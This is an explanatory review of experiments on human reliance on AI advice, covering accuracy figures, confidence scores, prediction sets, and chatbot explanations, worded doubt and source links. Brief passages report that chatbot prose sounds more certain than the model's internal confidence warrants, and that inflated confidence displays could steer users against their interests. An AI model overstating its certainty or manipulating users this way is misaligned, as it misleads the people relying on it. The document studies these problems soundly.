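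Suppose seven of the ten balls are green. A perfect adviser will say "green" 70% of the time and a useless one 50%, so an adviser who says "green" has a 0.7/(0.7 + 0.5) = 58% chance of being perfect. One who says "blue" has a 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5) = 38% chance. After "blue", the adviser's next answer will be right about 69% of the time. The second piece of advice is therefore not worth buying, because always guessing green is right 70% of the time.

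Participants bought the second piece of advice equally often regardless of what the first had been, and about half never changed their opinion of the adviser. They still tended to follow the advice they received. Their failure to make the inference is understandable, since it is subtle and nobody paid them for accurate beliefs about the adviser. But a user who never sees the right answers must often rely on such inferences.

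### When the advice gets worse

An algorithm may become less accurate after people start using it. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), 131 people sorted 216 images into two categories, first alone and later with advice from a supposed AI. Some judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated, and others sorted geometric shapes. The advice was right about 90% of the time for 72 images. Its accuracy then fell to 75%, 60% and 45% in successive blocks of 24 images, before returning to 90% for the last 72. Peters and Scharlau had told participants that the AI was very good but could make errors, and did not mention the decline.

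On a scale where zero means guessing, participants' ability to tell the categories apart fell from 2.0 to about 1.35 when the advice got worse, then returned to 2.0. Seeing many errors did not make them better at using the advice afterwards.

The paper's abstract reports that trust rose and distrust fell after accuracy declined, but its results, discussion and conclusion report the opposite, as Peters and Scharlau had predicted. In either case, the ratings barely changed when accuracy dropped from 90% to 75%, although errors more than doubled, and they changed clearly only after further drops.

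Peters and Scharlau also told about half of the participants to stay sceptical and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. Advice improved this group's performance by 0.85 on the same scale, compared with 0.89 for the others. The difference is slight and was reversed in one of the four sub-experiments, though the abstract describes the warning as making performance worse. Participants told to be sceptical benefited a little less from right advice and were at most slightly better protected from wrong advice. This is what one would expect if the warning made them doubt the AI in general without helping them see which answers were wrong.

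People did better in a set of perceptual experiments from 2022, in which the researchers told them that the algorithm was right 70% of the time, so they mainly had to learn their own accuracy. Participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. Training showed them that they were right on more than 90% of easy trials and, if they had practised the hard ones, barely better than chance on those. When they could request advice, they did so in roughly a third of hard trials and fewer than one in ten easy ones, which suggests they had grasped when they needed help. They still used the advice too little, scoring about 61% on the hard trials when copying the algorithm would have given them 70%.

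### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Feedback can also lead people to reject an algorithm that they should use. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to forecast how well business students had done, using data from their applications. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. Participants chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay. Before choosing, some saw how 15 of the model's forecasts had turned out, some saw how their own had turned out, some saw both, and some saw neither.

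People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. This was true even of those who had also seen their own or another person's results, although across the five studies 83% of them had seen the model do better. Seeing a person's errors did not make people significantly less likely to choose that person.

The difficulty of the task helps explain the reaction. Participants earned a dollar for each of their ten forecasts that came within five percentile points of the truth. The model's forecasts would have earned $1.78 on average and the participants' own $1.38, so even the model missed more than eight times in ten. Someone who expected a good model to be nearly always right would have been disappointed. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because seeing the model's results also made people less likely to choose it in another task, ranking American states by airline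 passengers, where their errors were almost twice as large as the model's.

In both this research and the dot-guessing experiment, seeing the right answers made people rely less on the algorithm. That helped them when the algorithm was badly biased and cost them money when it was better than they were. When people get feedback, they may find it easier to learn that an algorithm makes errors than to learn whether it makes fewer than they do.

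*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) appeared to find the opposite of algorithm aversion. In one experiment, 202 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph, received the same advice of 163 pounds, which was one pound too low, and estimated again. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it was the average estimate of earlier participants. People moved 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it, and 30% when they thought people had. Forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction gave similar results. The effect weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own.

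The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst's participants usually preferred the model if they had not seen any results, and that later papers often cited the 2015 work as evidence of a general dislike of algorithms, which it never claimed. In the weight experiment, people made a single estimate and never saw the algorithm fail. Both findings fit a simple account in which many people start with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see errors. That initial opinion does not reflect knowledge of the particular algorithm, since the advice in the weight experiment was identical and only the label changed.

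Later experiments suggest that the loss of confidence isn't inevitable. Biermann and colleagues argue that people will keep using an algorithm that errs if they can see why it fails in some conditions and not others. In the 2022 perceptual experiments, people who met many errors early on did not clearly request less advice later, perhaps because they already expected errors. In the chatbot research, people who received feedback followed AI advisers more often than human ones (83% against 65%), and a good track record benefited the AI advisers more. This suggests that people don't always hold machines to a harsher standard.

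*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) distinguishes people who avoid algorithms because they think they are less capable from people who simply dislike using them. Better information about accuracy could change the first group's minds but might do little for the second.

### Why learning is slow outside the laboratory

People learn about an algorithm from its errors, and a good algorithm makes few of them. Suppose one program is wrong in 5% of cases and another in 10%. Over 20 cases, the chance of seeing one or two errors is 57% with the better program and 56% with the worse one, so a user who sees one or two errors has learned almost nothing about which program they have.

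Learning where an algorithm fails takes even longer. Suppose the scan-reading program that is right on 99% of sharp scans and 60% of blurred ones reads 100 scans, about 23 of them blurred. It will make about ten errors, nine of them on blurred scans, for an overall accuracy of 90%. A doctor who learned the truth about every scan would probably notice the pattern, but one who learned it for only ten scans, two or three of them blurred, would see about one error, which isn't enough to show that blur is the problem.

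*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* lists several reasons why people outside the laboratory seldom get prompt feedback on advice. People tend to ask about things they don't know, so they can't easily spot mistakes. The results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear. A job application may be rejected for reasons unrelated to the advice the applicant followed, and some historical and personal questions never get a definite answer. Even when people see the outcomes, they may fail to learn from them, as some physicians have.

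An organisation can learn faster than any of its members because it can pool their cases. If 50 doctors each learn the truth about ten scans, the hospital has 500 results and about 50 errors to examine, enough to see that most of the errors involve blurred scans. Biermann and colleagues suggest that organisations should audit their algorithms instead of relying on individual users to detect bias. They note that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act discussed training and explanation as aids to human oversight, but not feedback.

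## Experiments on showing accuracy figures and confidence scores

An organisation that has audited its algorithm can tell users how reliable it is, by giving either one accuracy figure for the whole system or a confidence score beside each answer. In principle, users then don't have to learn this from the algorithm's errors. But in the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, various interventions meant to improve how people rely on algorithms helped in seven, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six.

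### One figure for the whole system

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports the best-known experiments on stated accuracy. In an online task, 1,994 people predicted, for 40 real speed dates, whether one person wanted to see the other again. After each prediction, they saw an algorithm's prediction and could switch to it. Some read that the algorithm had been right in 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of earlier cases, and others read no figure. Everyone saw the same predictions from the algorithm, so any difference between the groups came from the figure.

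People who were told the algorithm was 90% or 95% accurate generally switched to its answer more often than those who were told 60%, 70% or no figure. The effect was modest. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched. Halfway through, everyone learned their own score and that the algorithm had been right on 16 of the first 20 dates. After that, the stated accuracy explained only 1.4% of the variation. Paying some participants ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

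A second experiment, with 757 people, varied the track record. When the algorithm had been right on all of the first 20 dates, people who had read that it was 90% accurate still switched more often than those who had read 60%. When it had been right on only 11, that difference disappeared. In a third experiment, with 1,042 people, a better record led people to follow the algorithm more, whichever figure they had read. The stated figures in that experiment were further apart, at 50% and 90%, and they affected people's choices even after a record of 11 out of 20.

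This is roughly how a sensible person would weigh an algorithm's stated accuracy against its observed record. An algorithm with a true accuracy of 90% will get 16 or fewer out of 20 cases right about 13% of the time, so a record of 16 is little reason to discard the stated figure. It will get 11 or fewer right less than once in 10,000 times, so anyone who sees a record that poor should conclude that the figure doesn't apply to the cases in front of them.

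But these experiments measured how often people followed the algorithm, not whether they followed it in the right cases, and people can't identify those cases from one overall accuracy figure. To use such a figure, people must compare the algorithm's accuracy with their own, and an exploratory analysis by Yin and colleagues suggests that they did. Their trust tended to rise if the algorithm had been more accurate than they were on the first 20 dates, except when its accuracy on those dates fell far below the stated figure.

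People can also trust an algorithm more just because they see an accuracy figure. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) reports that people trying to spot fake hotel reviews accepted an algorithm's predictions more often when told it was right 50% of the time, which is no better than chance, than when given no figure. Explaining the figure as a frequency removed nearly all of this effect. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (2023), He, Buijsman and Gadiraju found that familiar analogies made stated accuracy easier to understand but did not necessarily improve reliance or joint performance.

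Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) read that an AI had been right in about 76% of past cases. Seeing its answers raised their accuracy substantially, but only to 49.8%. If the 76% figure held for these cases, copying every answer would have made them far more accurate. Explanations left accuracy about the same, at 48.8%. Each extra point of confidence in their own answer cut participants' odds of adopting a conflicting answer from the AI by about 42%. The test statistics imply a sample of only about 27 people, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

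### A poor adviser, with and without a label

Stated accuracy should matter most when the algorithm is worse than people expect. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested this with 545 people and transcripts of an American game show from the 1950s. In each episode, three contestants claimed to be the same person, and two were free to lie. Participants read five transcripts and picked the honest contestant in each. They then saw an AI's five picks and chose whether to replace each of their own. The AI was right on one, two or three of the five, and about half of the participants learned how many.

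| AI's accuracy | Participants knew it | Right before advice | Switched to the AI's pick | Right after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | no | 30% | 22% | 25% |
| 20% | yes | 25% | 14% | 25% |
| 40% | no | 40% | 24% | 38% |
| 40% | yes | 42% | 17% | 44% |
| 60% | no | 37% | 25% | 48% |
| 60% | yes | 36% | 23% | 46% |

Without the accuracy figure, people switched to the adviser's answer about equally often, whichever of the three advisers they had. On average, they expected the AI to be right on three of the five transcripts in each case. This was correct for the best adviser but much too high for the worst. The worst adviser lowered people's accuracy below their unaided level and below the 33% expected from random guessing.

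Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that revealing the poor adviser's accuracy let people recover. People who were told this figure switched less, but they ended with the same accuracy as those who weren't, about 25%. The informed group had done worse before seeing any advice, probably by chance. The claimed recovery therefore means only that this group did not fall below its own starting point.

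The results for the best adviser are less reassuring. Even people who knew that copying it every time would give 60% accuracy reached only 46%. Their own first guesses were right little more than a third of the time, but on average they estimated their chance of being right at about 60%, so they saw the adviser as no better than themselves. Telling people how accurate an algorithm is will do little for those who badly overestimate their own accuracy.

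### A confidence score for each case

Aviation researchers were testing case-by-case scores two decades ago. In an early flight-simulator experiment, *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew 20 approaches with icing. Pilots with a decision aid handled the ice better than unaided pilots when the aid was right, and worse when it was wrong. Wrong advice did more harm when the display showed commands than when it described the aircraft's condition.

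McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, studied 30 instructor pilots who each flew 28 approaches with a decision aid for icing. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw a continually updated display of its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. This last result suggests that pilots have an advantage over many users of algorithms, because the aircraft's behaviour soon gives them separate evidence about whether the advice was right.

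A confidence score may change what people do without improving the result. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had 72 people online judge from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Some of them saw how many times out of ten the algorithm was right about similar people, a score the researchers had checked was well calibrated. The scores led people to trust the algorithm more when its confidence was high, even in a version where they had to hand over the decision without seeing its answer, but did not make their decisions more accurate.

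In its review of this work, *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) explains that this is because people also struggled with the cases in which the algorithm had low confidence. A low score is a reason to use one's own judgement only if that judgement is better than the algorithm's on those cases.

In a hypothetical set of 200 cases, 100 are clear and 100 are murky. The algorithm is right on 95 of the clear cases and 65 of the murky ones, or 80% overall, and its confidence is low on the murky ones. Two people are each right in 75% of all cases. Both follow the algorithm on clear cases and their own judgment on murky ones.

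| | Right on clear cases, alone | Right on murky cases, alone | Right overall, using the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 95 | 65 | – |
| First person | 75 | 75 | 170 of 200 (85%) |
| Second person | 90 | 60 | 155 of 200 (77.5%) |

The first person outperformed the algorithm, while the second would have done better by always following its advice. Both responded to the score in the same way, but only the first fits the theoretical model's assumption that people are equally accurate in every case.

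Zhang and colleagues gave some participants a version of the algorithm that ignored marital status, the most informative item. These participants could see marital status and knew that the algorithm didn't use it. But leaving it out lowered the algorithm's accuracy only from 84% to 83%, so participants could correct few errors with the extra information. The experiment also had only nine people in each of eight conditions, so it could have missed a small improvement.

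Users often see several numbers at once. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, used the speed-dating task again with 1,224 people. Each person saw a stated accuracy (60% or 90%) and a confidence score for each prediction. The scores were between 50% and 80% for some people and between 80% and 100% for others. After 20 dates, everyone also learned how often the algorithm had been right so far (55% or 95%). The table gives the effects on the next 20 dates in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large.

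| What differed between groups | Belief that predictions were right | Switching to the algorithm's answer | Self-reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| high or low confidence scores | 0.56 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| stated accuracy of 90% or 60% | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.10 (uncertain) |
| observed accuracy of 95% or 55% | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Higher confidence scores made people think the predictions were more likely to be right but did not clearly make them follow the predictions more. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as an estimate. They also note that participants reported their beliefs on the same scale as the scores, and so may have anchored on the number they had just seen.

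This result doesn't contradict the income experiment. Each participant here saw scores from only one band, so the experiment compared users of a generally confident algorithm with users of a generally unconfident one. It didn't test whether someone relies on an algorithm more in cases where its score is higher. Ignoring the scores may also have done participants little harm, because for three of the four algorithms the correlation between confidence and being right was only 0.18 to 0.28.

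The algorithms' track records influenced behaviour most, although they covered only 20 dates and were poor predictors of later accuracy. On the next 20 dates, all the algorithms made the same predictions and were right on 16 (80%). People who had seen a record of 55% therefore tended to reject advice that was more accurate than their own judgement, which was right about 63% of the time.

### When the score is wrong

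Confidence scores can be poorly calibrated. In a puzzle task that Poelitz and colleagues analysed, an AI had to pick the piece its human partner described. The probabilities it computed for its choices averaged 97%, but only 53% of the choices were right. Asking the model separately how likely each piece was to be the right one reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 44 to 15 percentage points.

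Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, examined whether users notice when an algorithm's confidence doesn't match its accuracy. In two experiments with 126 people each, participants decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People working alone were right about 65% of the time, and the algorithm was right 70% of the time. Its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. After ten practice photographs, participants said whether its confidence was too low, about right or too high, and then judged 30 more photographs.

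In the first experiment, participants received no help. In the second, the researchers told them at the start whether the algorithm was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and gave them feedback during practice.

| Average confidence | Noticed the error, without help | Noticed the error, with help | Accuracy gain from advice, without help | Accuracy gain from advice, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
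| 60% (too low) | 29% | 76% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | – | – | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 26% | 74% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

Calibrated confidence scores raised accuracy by 12 points, from 65% to about 77%, which was better than either the people or the algorithm alone. When the scores were ten points too high or too low, the gain shrank by a third or more.

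Without help, people noticed the error no more often than if they had chosen at random among the three answers, and most thought the confidence was about right. They had almost no basis for judging it because they never saw the correct answers. Even feedback on ten photographs would have been too little to reveal a ten-point error reliably. The high rates in the second experiment therefore mostly show that people had read and remembered the message.

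Knowing that the algorithm's confidence scores were wrong barely improved people's decisions. Those who knew it was overconfident followed wrong advice less often (32%, against 41% without help), but they also rejected more right advice. They came to distrust its answers as well as its confidence scores, although the answers were just as accurate as in the other groups. Those who knew it was underconfident should have followed it more but did not.

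The wording of the message may partly explain this result. It gave the direction of the error but not its size, and its example of overconfidence was an AI that reports 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time. A reader who took this literally would have subtracted 20 percentage points instead of 10. Li and colleagues also recruited participants for the two experiments separately, so the comparison between experiments is weaker than the comparisons within each.

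However, exaggerated confidence can sometimes help. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou used data from thousands of interactions to model how people respond to advice at different levels of confidence. They then adjusted the displayed confidence to improve people's final answers. In four tasks with hundreds of participants, overstating the algorithm's confidence improved those answers on a measure that combined accuracy with the person's own confidence.

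Exaggerating an algorithm's confidence can improve decisions if people give advice too little weight. Someone who thinks an answer is 50% likely, and moves a third of the way towards an algorithm that reports 80%, ends at 60%. If the display shows 95% instead, they end at 65%, which is closer to the estimate the evidence supports. When the algorithm is wrong, the same exaggeration pushes them further in the wrong direction, so it helps overall only if the algorithm is right often enough.

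The two results are compatible because Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted the distortion to the way people actually used the advice, while Li and colleagues raised the average by ten points without doing so. But a display that works by exaggerating may stop working once users find out, given how people reacted to news of overconfidence in the city experiment. Li and colleagues also warn that a company could use the same technique to steer users towards choices that harm them. Poelitz and colleagues found that doubt expressed in words helped when it marked the AI's actual errors and could do more harm than good when it was poorly targeted.

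### Lists of possible answers

An algorithm can also show uncertainty by listing several possible answers. Conformal prediction builds these lists, called prediction sets, so that they include the correct answer at a chosen rate. It works even if the algorithm's confidence scores are badly calibrated.

For example, a program scores each photograph of a rash for eczema, psoriasis and ringworm, with the three scores adding up to 100%. Its makers want it to list possible diagnoses for each photograph, and they want the list to contain the right one 80% of the time. They take nine past photographs with known diagnoses and record the score the program gave the right diagnosis in each: 92%, 85%, 81%, 74%, 66%, 58%, 45%, 30% and 12%. The second-lowest score, 30%, becomes the cut-off, so the list for a new photograph includes every diagnosis that scores at least 30%.

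| New photograph | Eczema | Psoriasis | Ringworm | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | 88% | 8% | 4% | eczema |
| unclear | 40% | 35% | 25% | eczema, psoriasis |

The 80% figure follows from ranking the new photograph with the nine old ones by the score of the right diagnosis. If all ten come from the same population, the new one is equally likely to take any of the ten places. Its list omits the right diagnosis only if it takes one of the two lowest places, which happens two times in ten. In general, with *n* past cases and an allowed error rate *α*, the cut-off is the *k*th-lowest score, where *k* is *α*(*n* + 1) rounded down. The scores do not need to be calibrated. Poor scores make the lists longer and less useful, but the lists still contain the right diagnosis at the chosen rate.

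The guarantee is an average over all cases and over the choice of past photographs, so real systems use hundreds or thousands of past photographs instead of nine. Like an overall accuracy figure, the 80% can hide a much lower rate for blurred photographs than for sharp ones. The guarantee also fails if new patients differ from the past ones. The length of the list still gives some information about each case, since a longer list means the program could rule out less.

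*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which some participants saw conformal lists, which vary in length, and others saw fixed-length lists that contained the correct answer just as often. People who saw the conformal lists were more accurate. Since both groups saw alternatives, the benefit probably came from fitting the length of the list to the difficulty of the case.

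Conformal lists have a smaller advantage over simpler displays. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues compared them with the algorithm's single best answer and with its top few answers. On easy images, people with conformal lists did no better than people with the other displays, and sometimes did worse. The lists, especially short ones, had some advantage on images unlike those the algorithm had learned from.

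These displays leave people free to ignore the list. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2024), Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez ran an experiment with 2,751 participants, some of whom could choose only from the list. Those participants did better than people who could also choose an answer outside it. People restricted to the list don't have to judge when to trust the algorithm, only which of the listed answers is right. But when the right answer is missing, they can't correct the mistake even if they notice it.

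## Experiments with chatbots: worded doubt, explanations and sources

Chatbots run on language models, programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. They reply in prose and rarely display a confidence score or a list of possible answers, so users have to judge each reply by how it reads. People who don't know an answer often hesitate, stay vague or admit it, but a chatbot's wrong answers are usually as fluent and detailed as its right ones.

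The model often has some information about whether its answer is right. On a multiple-choice question, for instance, it computes a probability for each option, and the probability of the option it picks can serve as a confidence score. But users don't normally see this score, and the wording of the reply may not match it. A model that gives option C a probability of only 46% may still write a confident paragraph defending C.

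### What readers infer from an explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information reaches the reader. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. In the first set of experiments, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

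In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. Readers' estimates were higher for the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Readers who thought they knew the subject well did no better. The models' prose therefore failed to convey most of the information in their internal confidence.

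Readers also thought the models were more accurate than they were. With GPT-3.5, their estimates missed the true accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average. The choice of questions probably inflated this figure. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions on which the model's confidence ranged from low to high. GPT-3.5 got only 55% of them right, and people used to better performance would guess too high. But the choice of questions does little to explain why readers struggled to tell right answers from wrong ones, since a mix of low- and high-confidence answers should be easier to sort.

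Another 179 people read explanations that varied in length and tone. The long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest were bare statements of about nine words. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements. A long, detailed explanation from a person may be a sign of knowledge, but a language model can produce one as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one.

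The tone of each explanation was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of the model's real confidence. To estimate the effect of honest wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses whose tone happened to match the model's confidence. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But readers' own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate. A warning that an answer is doubtful, like a numerical confidence score, helps only people who have a better answer or can find one, and most of these readers had nothing better. When people in the multiple-choice experiments departed from the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

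Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model's prose sounds more certain than its internal confidence warrants. First, developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed answers. Second, a model generates its answer before its explanation, so it produces an explanation that fits the answer. The experiments did not test either hypothesis.

### Putting doubt into words

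*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that participants in a trivia task relied more on answers that were worded with more certainty. Given the choice of relying on an answer or looking it up, they relied on answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52%, "I'm pretty certain it's" 80% and "I am certain it's" 96%. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty certain" may be partly noise.

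*I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) tested worded doubt in a more realistic setting. Its 404 participants answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Most also saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had given in July 2023, with links to sources. Four of the eight answers were right. For some participants, half the answers began by expressing doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonally ("It's unclear, but it seems…").

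| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Right | Searched the web themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| no AI | 58% | 74% | 93% |
| AI answers without doubt | 81% | 64% | 19% |
| AI answers, half with first-person doubt | 75% | 73% | 27% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal doubt | 78% | 68% | 23% |

First-person doubt significantly improved accuracy, while the smaller gain from impersonal doubt could be chance. Because the AI was right on exactly half of the questions, the averages also imply how people treated its right and wrong answers. Without doubt, people accepted about 95% of the right answers and 67% of the wrong ones. With first-person doubt, they accepted at least as many of the right answers but only about 52% of the wrong ones. (These splits are rough, because the published averages are estimates from a statistical model.)

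The researchers attached the doubt to answers at random, so it can't have shown people which answers were wrong, even though this result looks like the selective distrust that users need. More likely, it prompted people to check the answers, which exposed the errors. In the group that saw first-person doubt, people said they had searched the web for 34% of the doubtful answers and 23% of the others. They were about equally accurate on both, so the doubt may have made them warier of the AI in general.

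Even with this help, people did no better than those who had no AI. An adviser that is right on half of a set of yes-or-no questions is no better than a coin toss, so the experiment shows the harm a useless adviser can do rather than the effect of a typical one. The harm arose because people with the AI mostly stopped searching for themselves.

Labels and percentages shown beside a chatbot's answer seem to have weaker effects. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with indicators of confidence or sources. The indicators had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw. The experiment did not test whether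 the indicators changed people's decisions.

Part of the difficulty may be that users interpret "confidence" differently. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people, and some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as how closely the answer followed its source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

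### Explanations and source links

An explanation could help users by giving them something to check, or mislead them by making a wrong answer more convincing. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested for both effects by giving 308 people hard factual questions with two possible answers. Each participant saw answers from an invented chatbot, half of which were wrong. ChatGPT wrote the explanations in summer 2024, including arguments for the wrong answers when asked to, and the source links came from Perplexity, an AI search engine.

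| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 67% | 78% | 45% |
| explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% |
| three source links | 73% | 68% | 53% |
| explanation and links | 80% | 77% | 52% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Source links made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The gain was modest, since tossing a coin would have been right 50% of the time. People accepted wrong answers so readily partly because Kim and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong.

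Links helped most when people opened them. When the chatbot was wrong, people who clicked on a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. The people who clicked may also have been more careful in general, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on any. The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, whereas chatbots and AI search engines sometimes cite sources that don't support the answer or don't exist.

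Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. The contradictions came from only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways. If the effect is real, some readers catch an error they can check with simple arithmetic, but most still accept the answer.

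People who can search the web don't necessarily check the answers that most need checking. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people a chatbot that was wrong on three of six factual questions, and recorded the web pages they visited. Whether someone checked an answer depended mainly on their prior attitudes, such as how much they already trusted chatbots, and little on the answer itself. Some people checked every answer and others checked none. A warm conversational style also led people to agree more often with the chatbot's wrong answers. Participants earned ten pence for each question they answered, right or wrong, so they had little financial reason to check.

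### Two experiments with law school questions

Designers have tried adding warnings or obstacles to a chatbot's advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three such changes on 400 people recruited online. Participants answered two hard reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question first without help, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The researchers made sure the advice was often wrong.

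Everyone saw an explanation with the advice. One group also saw a reminder to verify the information, and another saw red highlighting on words to which the model had given low probability. A third group read an argument that never stated its answer, so they had to work out which answer it supported. The table shows how often people switched to the advice on the LSAT questions when it differed from their first answer.

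| Form of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| answer and explanation | 66% | 56% |
| with a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| with uncertain words in red | 52% | 38% |
| argument without a stated answer | 58% | 37% |

All three aids reduced overreliance. But the red highlighting and the unstated answer also seem to have made people less likely to follow right advice, which suggests that they made people more cautious in general more than they improved their judgement. Bo and colleagues divide the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice, and only the reminder significantly improved this ratio, from 1.17 to 1.62. Even this evidence is weak, because a result that strong would arise by chance about one time in 25, and the paper makes twelve such comparisons without adjusting for their number. Accuracy did not differ significantly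 between the groups. Overall, people were right 36% of the time alone and 46% with advice, and would have reached 62% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice.

None of the aids improved the ratio for the jars. When the advice left out the final calculation, many people ignored it whether it was good or bad. The share who moved at all towards the advice fell from 91% to 67% when it was helpful and from 85% to 57% when it was unhelpful.

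Other research suggests that a standing reminder is unlikely to help much. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of experiments on chatbot errors, concludes that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. For example, the notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail look more promising, though few experiments have tested them. Bo and colleagues caution that users may learn to ignore a reminder that appears with every answer.

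*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports a more encouraging result, also with LSAT questions. Eighty university students in science and engineering each answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which got six of the ten right. The students were split evenly between four kinds of help.

| What came with ChatGPT-5's answer | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Right overall |
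|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| its own explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| its probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who saw the model's own explanations accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones. They were the only group to beat the 60% they would have scored by copying every answer the model gave. The evidence that explanations improved accuracy is strong for such a small experiment, but it is weaker for correcting errors, where the comparison is between 38 corrections out of 80 and 22 out of 80. The paper also prints the same test statistic for both results, so one of them is probably a copying error.

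Two differences between the experiments help reconcile their results. Everyone in the experiment by Bo and colleagues received an explanation, so it tested what warnings and obstacles add to explanations, not whether explanations help. The students in the other experiment also earned ten shekels for each right answer, while Bo's participants could earn a bonus of at most 26 cents in total.

Explanations helped more here than in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, perhaps because an LSAT question contains everything needed to check the argument. A careful reader can find the faulty step in a bad explanation and may discover the right answer in the process. But a reader who doesn't know how much water lungs contain can't detect a false figure by reasoning alone.

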